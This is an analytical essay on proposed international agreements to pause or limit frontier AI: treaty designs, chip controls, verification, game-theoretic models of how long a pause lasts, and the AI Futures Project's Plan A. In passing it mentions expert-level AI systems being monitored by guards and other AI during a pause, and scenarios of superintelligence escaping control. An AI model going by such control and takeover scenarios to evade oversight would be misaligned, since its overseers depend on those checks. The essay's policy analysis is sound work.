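Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

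The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI does not limit chips or training. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

Leaders of 20 countries signed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan, India and the two AI powers among the absentees. Epoch AI's rough estimates for 2025 put the signatories' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at a tenth at most.

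Some signatories have more influence over the chip supply than that figure suggests. ASML makes its lithography machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make most of the other essential components and equipment produced outside the United States, did not sign.

### Four designs for a stronger agreement

Four proposals are more ambitious and differ mainly in which states would have to start. Scher and colleagues, whose draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would start with the United States and China. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a supervised facility. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes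 the agreement harder to verify.

In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The certification scheme by Trager and colleagues is similar, but covers only civilian AI and restricts imports as well as exports.

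In the fourth proposal, Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) describe how *middle powers*, meaning significant states other than the United States and China, might prevent superintelligence. Their agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population.

| Proposal | Who starts | What it limits | Treatment of outside states | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
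| MIRI draft | United States and China | Large training runs, unsupervised chips, some research | Benefits for joining, then trade and chip bans, sanctions and disruption | Small runs and clusters, models that already exist |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that control chip supply | Exports of advanced chips | No advanced chips | Training in states with certified regulation |
| Jurisdictional certification | Any willing group of states | Civilian AI that fails minimum standards | Limits on AI-related imports and on chip exports | Military and intelligence systems |
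| Middle-power plan | States with 20 percent of world GDP and population | Development of superintelligence | Escalating penalties, including against superpowers | AI that does not lead towards superintelligence |

The designs would fail in different circumstances. The agreement in the MIRI draft could not start if either the United States or China refused to join. Belfield's agreement could operate without China, but it would then resemble the existing chip controls with an added demand for safety rules. Certification depends on large import markets and would do little about a military project. The middle-power plan is meant for the case where both superpowers may refuse, so it would need more coercion than the other designs, and the middle powers are the states least able to apply it.

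MIRI's quantity exemption tightly limits what a single site can do. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million, could do it in 18 days if connecting them over the internet did not slow them down. In practice it would slow them considerably, but inspectors would still have to look for coordinated groups of small sites.

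MIRI's draft also contains something close to a status exemption. It preserves the use of current AI, including models trained above the new limit, so American and Chinese companies would keep systems that a company in a latecomer country could not lawfully build. The NPT similarly let the five nuclear powers keep weapons that other members could not acquire. The comparison is imperfect because the draft would stop the leading states from training anything larger, and other countries could use many of the existing models.

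### How the MIRI draft would treat outside states

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The first incentive is access to AI chips for permitted purposes in supervised facilities, and perhaps help with security. This resembles the NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology. It would probably attract a government that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, but not one that wants superintelligence for military advantage.

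The chips might also remain in a country that left the agreement. A country with 10,000 H100s that expelled its inspectors could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Members could avoid this by keeping the chips on their own territory and selling AI services over the internet, but customers would depend on foreign governments that could cut them off.

An outside state would also face import bans. A ban on AI products would hurt a country that sells AI services abroad but not one that trains a model for its own army. A ban on goods made with the help of AI would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether AI helped to design a gearbox. The Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on banning goods made with CFCs for a similar reason. A ban on all trade would be far stronger, since the United States and China together produce over 40 percent of world output, but it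 would also cost the members more, so they would be more tempted to end it early.

Denying chips to states outside the agreement looks more promising. If China were in the coalition, Chinese manufacturers would also have to refuse to sell to them, which would remove the main alternative to American suppliers. Smugglers could still supply a determined state, as they have supplied China.

However, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, only a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would not by itself be a disaster. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give members some time to find the data centre. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so the draft restricts research as well as chips.

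Those research restrictions would also apply to members' citizens abroad. International law allows this, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its parties to outlaw chemical weapons work by their citizens anywhere. The restrictions might deter researchers who have families or property at home. They would not bind citizens of outside states who trained in a member state and then returned home, and a member could not arrest an emigrant without the host country's help.

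Paying researchers to do other work might achieve more. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that funded civilian work by former Soviet weapons scientists. AI researchers would be more expensive because private companies also want to hire them.

If pressure failed, the draft would allow members to disrupt the outside state's project through *protective actions*, escalating from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage and, as a last resort, attacks on AI facilities. A large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage, so the threat could work against a weak state that had concentrated its chips in one place. But an attack would not destroy copies of a model or an algorithm stored elsewhere. Similarly, after the strikes on Iran, inspectors could not account for its enriched uranium.

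Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and attacking one of them to prevent an AI catastrophe could start a nuclear war. Members might also disagree about attacking a state allied with one of them. Russia presents both problems, and it has already lived under heavy sanctions for years.

The draft's measures therefore suit a world in which only a few weak states stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think a coalition that took the danger seriously could either bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. That is plausible for a country that imports all its chips, but much less so for a nuclear-armed state with its own chip industry. China's chip industry is one reason Scher and colleagues want it among the founders.

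### Coercing states that never agreed

Critics can object that such measures impose a treaty on states that did not consent to it. Under international law, a state may generally refuse to sell chips to another. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state need not continue trade relations unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. Import bans are harder to defend because most countries belong to the World Trade Organization. Its rules contain a security exception, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that governments cannot simply declare that it applies.

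Using force against an outside state raises a much more serious objection. A state may take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be unlawful, against a state that has broken an obligation owed to it. But countermeasures may not include force, and an outside state has not broken a treaty it never joined. Self-defence would not apply either, because training a model is not an armed attack. Russia, Britain or France could also veto a Security Council resolution authorising force.

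Supporters of an AI agreement could look for a duty that already binds states outside it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires all states, whatever treaties they have joined, to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate and the environment. A lawyer might extend that reasoning to AI, but no court has done so, and breaching such a duty would not justify a military strike.

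The paper's main answer is that many people put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If the paper is right about the danger, a government might break the law to prevent it and accept the consequences. But other governments could then use the same argument on weaker evidence. If a treaty lets members act against *imminent* development of superintelligence, someone also has to decide what counts as imminent, and that would probably be the states with the most powerful armies.

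### Retaliation against smaller states

The middle-power plan reverses the usual direction of pressure. The 20 countries that signed the September call would not be enough to start it. They account for roughly 15 percent of world output at market exchange rates and about 6 percent of world population. Adding India would raise their share of population to about 24 percent but leave them just short of the output threshold. Adding Britain as well would take them past both thresholds. Like other minimum-participation clauses, these thresholds would leave early joiners with little risk.

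The United States could then put pressure on the coalition's members. Canada sold it goods worth nearly a fifth of Canadian GDP in 2024, while American sales to Canada came to about 1 percent of American GDP. Eleven of the 20 signatories belong to NATO and rely on American military protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw, as it did with South Korea in the 1970s. It could also offer one member better trade terms for leaving, and each departure would weaken the coalition's threats. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

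Amadori and colleagues argue that middle powers would have more to lose by doing nothing. A superpower that developed superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. On that view, a trade war would be a small harm by comparison. But each member would suffer that harm immediately for an uncertain benefit, and would be tempted to free-ride by leaving the others to confront Washington.

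A narrower coalition might have better prospects. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, optics, chemicals, memory and manufacturing that neither superpower could quickly replace. Together they could do more to slow AI than a much larger group with no role in making chips. They are also unusually exposed to American pressure, because the Dutch company ASML depends on American components, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for their defence.

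### Who would control the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The Council could admit others with significant power or influence over AI. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly, for instance by lowering the training limits when algorithms improve.

The same arrangement would let two governments decide which data centres other countries could run and which research their scientists could do. The two governments might be slow to admit that AI had become safe if the controls also protected their advantage. Smaller states learned from the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 that powerful members have little reason to give up a privilege that never expires. A government that tracks chips, interviews researchers and prohibits some kinds of research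 could also turn those powers against its domestic critics.

The authors acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think it is smaller than on the present path, where a company or government might gain control of superintelligence. Whether it is smaller depends on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If it is decades away, the agreement would create new powers long before it prevented anything. An expiry date, or seats on the Council for states without large AI industries, would reduce the risk of abuse but make quick decisions harder.

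Belfield's broader plan also concentrates power by having the United States and its allies run a joint project, alongside the chip agreement, to train the most advanced models. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to one company or country. If a rule denied China chips while its rivals trained larger models, China would probably see it as an embargo, however carefully an international agency worded the certificate.

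Certification spreads power more widely because the international body judges only whether a country enforces the standards. The Financial Action Task Force's experience suggests that influential members may still escape the scrutiny they impose on others.

### Whether anyone could verify China

Many American critics judge these proposals mainly by whether China would secretly continue AI development. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. China makes some of its own chips, and estimates of how many foreign ones it has obtained vary widely. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors missed 5 percent of them, those 50,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ in about two months.

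Scher and colleagues would verify compliance by combining chip sales records, power consumption, satellite and other intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable monitoring devices. Fifty thousand H100s in one place would need roughly 70 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and a load that large is difficult to conceal. Dividing the chips among many sites would make each site less visible, but it would slow the training and involve more people who might reveal it.

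The draft also lets the United States and China check each other independently, since neither would accept an international body's word alone. China has equally good reasons to doubt the United States, which has more chips and many more private data centres. But close inspection could reveal military uses, commercial secrets or weaknesses in a data centre's defences, as Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control would predict. The authors accept this risk and warn that verification will get harder if chip production spreads to more countries before negotiations begin.

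Neither government seems close to accepting this much access. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Washington tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

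Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and they describe stages by which governments could build up to the full agreement. Exchanging incident reports could be a useful early step because each report would give the other side something to check. But neither government would learn from the exchange how many chips the other has, which an inspector would need to know first.

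## How long a partial pause on AI can last

An agreement that cannot stop outside states may still delay advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimated a delay of about six months if only the United States paused, and a couple of years if China paused too. Both figures measure the time from when the leaders stop until the next developer reaches the same point. They add that it is unclear how long anyone would then take to reach superintelligence, so the full delay could be longer.

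The value of a pause depends on how people use the time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, says that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. His colleague Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. But if researchers learned nothing about safety in that decade, the danger at its end would be much the same.

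### How far behind the followers are

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap is the time Chinese developers took to match the best American score on an index of benchmark tests. The estimate excludes unreleased models, and models with equal scores may not perform equally well at harder work.

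Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models running on a single high-end gaming graphics card could match the best models of six to 12 months earlier. This lag measures how quickly a capability spreads to ordinary users, who could not train such a model themselves or improve it much.

The gap in computing power is wider. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. If Chinese developers stay within a year of the leaders with so little computing power, they are probably learning a good deal from those leaders. The figure of a couple of years for the next country after China is a judgment rather than a measurement.

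### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances both through its own research and through *diffusion*, or picking up methods from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them, so it contributes less as the gap narrows.

Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and both countries advance by 10 units a month, which puts the follower six months behind. The follower gets 2 of its 10 units from its own research and 8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed, because diffusion shrinks with the gap. Once the gap has halved to 30 units, diffusion supplies only 4 units a month, and near the end the follower advances by little more than the 2 units from its own research.

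Gan's full version gives almost the same result. The follower starts six months behind, draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. But Gan took the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and inferred the 81 percent from them. In a simpler version of the model, a four-month lead would imply that 94 percent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent.

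A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by guarding its methods or by restricting the follower's chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan does not estimate how hard either would be.

The model has only two countries, so applying it to a third is an inference. Suppose a third developer is 120 units behind the two leaders and keeps pace with them by gaining 1 unit a month from its own research and 9 from diffusion. If both leaders stop and the third developer's own research speeds up as Gan assumes, doubling every year, it catches up in about 21 months. If supplier states deny it new chips and its own research stays at 1 unit a month, it needs about 31 months. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a supplier coalition could extend a pause that an outside state ignores.

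### Why the time to respond shrinks

A pause by both leading countries can last longer than the 12 months, but each has to worry that the other is advancing in secret. The *response window* is the time a country has to respond to such an advance before it is too late.

This window shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A government that starts cheating after a year begins from the same capabilities as one that cheated on the first day, but its research therefore runs twice as fast.

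A shorter window gives inspectors less time to find a breach, so they have to inspect more intensively, which costs more. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 1 from a race, 2.5 from a pause that both observe, and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. To deter cheating, inspectors need about a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window.

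| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the payoff falls to 1, the same as in a race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8, where the model stops applying. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 a cheat would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

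Other factors also affect how long cooperation can last. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. If the follower promises to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the basic monitoring cost.

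*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance, and disaster becomes possible once capabilities move ahead of safety. A company that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier but does not always rule out a race.

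Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that some have no evidence behind them. The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country, and it leaves out the military secrets they might learn. If the United States is the leader, the model fixes the follower's window for responding to American cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Even when monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success, which is a serious risk if one secret project could cause a catastrophe.

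The threat to restart also relies on payoffs that assume a milder danger than the scenario Gan uses to calibrate the rest of the model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat would not deter anyone. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The exact dates therefore deserve little weight, but the more general point, that growing computing power makes a pause harder to police, depends much less on the payoffs.

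### What the extra time could achieve

Gan also simulates how much a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe. The reduction depends on what the paused country does with its chips, and on whether the first country to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field can remove the danger its rival poses.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish removes the other's danger | Chance if both programmes continue to the end |
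|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives its chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Under the more hopeful assumption, a year of safety research makes an enormous difference, while a year of ordinary business makes very little. Under the other assumption, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the trailing country has done less safety research and still has to finish its programme. Outside states would probably create the same problem. A pause reduces the risk from their projects only if they adopt the safety methods that researchers develop during it, or if somebody can stop them afterwards.

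These percentages come from a scenario with an unusually high risk, a 75 percent chance that the leader's unrestrained development causes a catastrophe. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tests 25 percent.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a detailed plan for using such a delay. It describes a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, put their chips under joint inspection, and let companies train more capable models up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

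During the pause, these expert-level systems work on making superintelligence safe while guards and other AI systems watch them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan avoids a longer pause partly because the deal would probably fall apart eventually.

In Alexander's account, other countries join later as observers with little real say. They agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create. He says their participation is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a broader deal that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate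 its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

Alexander seems too relaxed about other countries. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, Europe 5 percent, and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. Europe and those other countries would together have slightly more than China. They do not run a joint project, but they could pool their chips if they disliked the terms of the deal.

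The plan is meant to tolerate some cheating. It projects that inspectors will trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the large data centres that house most of them. In the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, roughly half of which are used for AI research. If China held 15 percent of the world total, the 1.5 percent left untraced would be about 450,000, close to the scenario's figure.

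Alexander reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even though superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. A shortage of computing power could explain the difference. The chips doing AI research in the scenario outnumber the hidden ones by about 200 to one. If research speed doubles with every fourfold increase in computing power, as Gan assumes, they would support research about 14 times as fast, so work that took the leading companies a year could take the covert project about 14 years.

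The size of the hidden stock is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Inspectors might trace many of these, and others would wear out before 2035. But half a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, so the project would be weak only compared with declared projects. If researchers found that dangerous AI needed much less computing power than expected, this relative weakness would offer little protection.

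Plan A addresses the shrinking window in Gan's model by keeping new chips in inspected data centres, where a cheat could not secretly use them. Kokotajlo expects inspection to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, whereas in Gan's example monitoring takes more than half of each country's gain from cooperating even at the start. If Kokotajlo is right about the cost, and inspectors can keep control of the chips, a five-year pause looks less far-fetched than month 18.9 suggests.

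The politics may be harder. Semafor compared the plan to a "fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly put aside their own interests. The people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Where critics expect Plan A to fail

Critics who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement worried most about algorithms. One argued that researchers who can still share ideas will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Alexander accepts that a deal between countries that distrust each other would become impossible once a university's computers could train a dangerous system. He thinks that point is at most decades away and sees this as another reason to use the pause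 quickly.

The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress partly by making companies publish their research, so that they gain less from each discovery. But the company that makes a discovery may still profit from being first. Published methods also reach covert projects and states outside the agreement, and anyone could use them to improve models that are already available to download. A podcast host reported that one of the plan's authors had accepted that slowing progress would depend mostly on regulators, not transparency.

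Keeping discoveries secret would create a different danger. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits on sharing research, but fears they would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

Regulators in third countries could be another weak point. One critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a small improvement, with a lenient regulator's approval. By the time American officials realise that the method makes models more capable, European and American companies have copied it, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small step. The critic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half through such regulation. The problem would remain even after these countries joined the agreement if each judged its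 own companies by its own standards.

Chips made outside the deal would undermine it more directly. Alexander assumes that all the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries those two can easily control. That may be true in 2029, but a country facing ten years of restrictions would have the same reason to build its own chip industry that China has had since 2022.

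The post *Plan A* reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who compares the chips inside the deal to "dry tinder". The plan lets computing capacity grow while restricting how companies use it, so if the deal collapsed, they could quickly turn a huge stock of chips to building superintelligence. Inspection would no longer keep those chips out of the race, and the shrinking window in Gan's model would return all at once.

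Governments could instead restrict the chips themselves. The critic who imagined the Indian company proposes destroying many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them, and expects that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. If the agreement collapsed, governments would then have time to negotiate another. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that 100,000 hidden chips would be a much greater advantage if most other chips had been destroyed.
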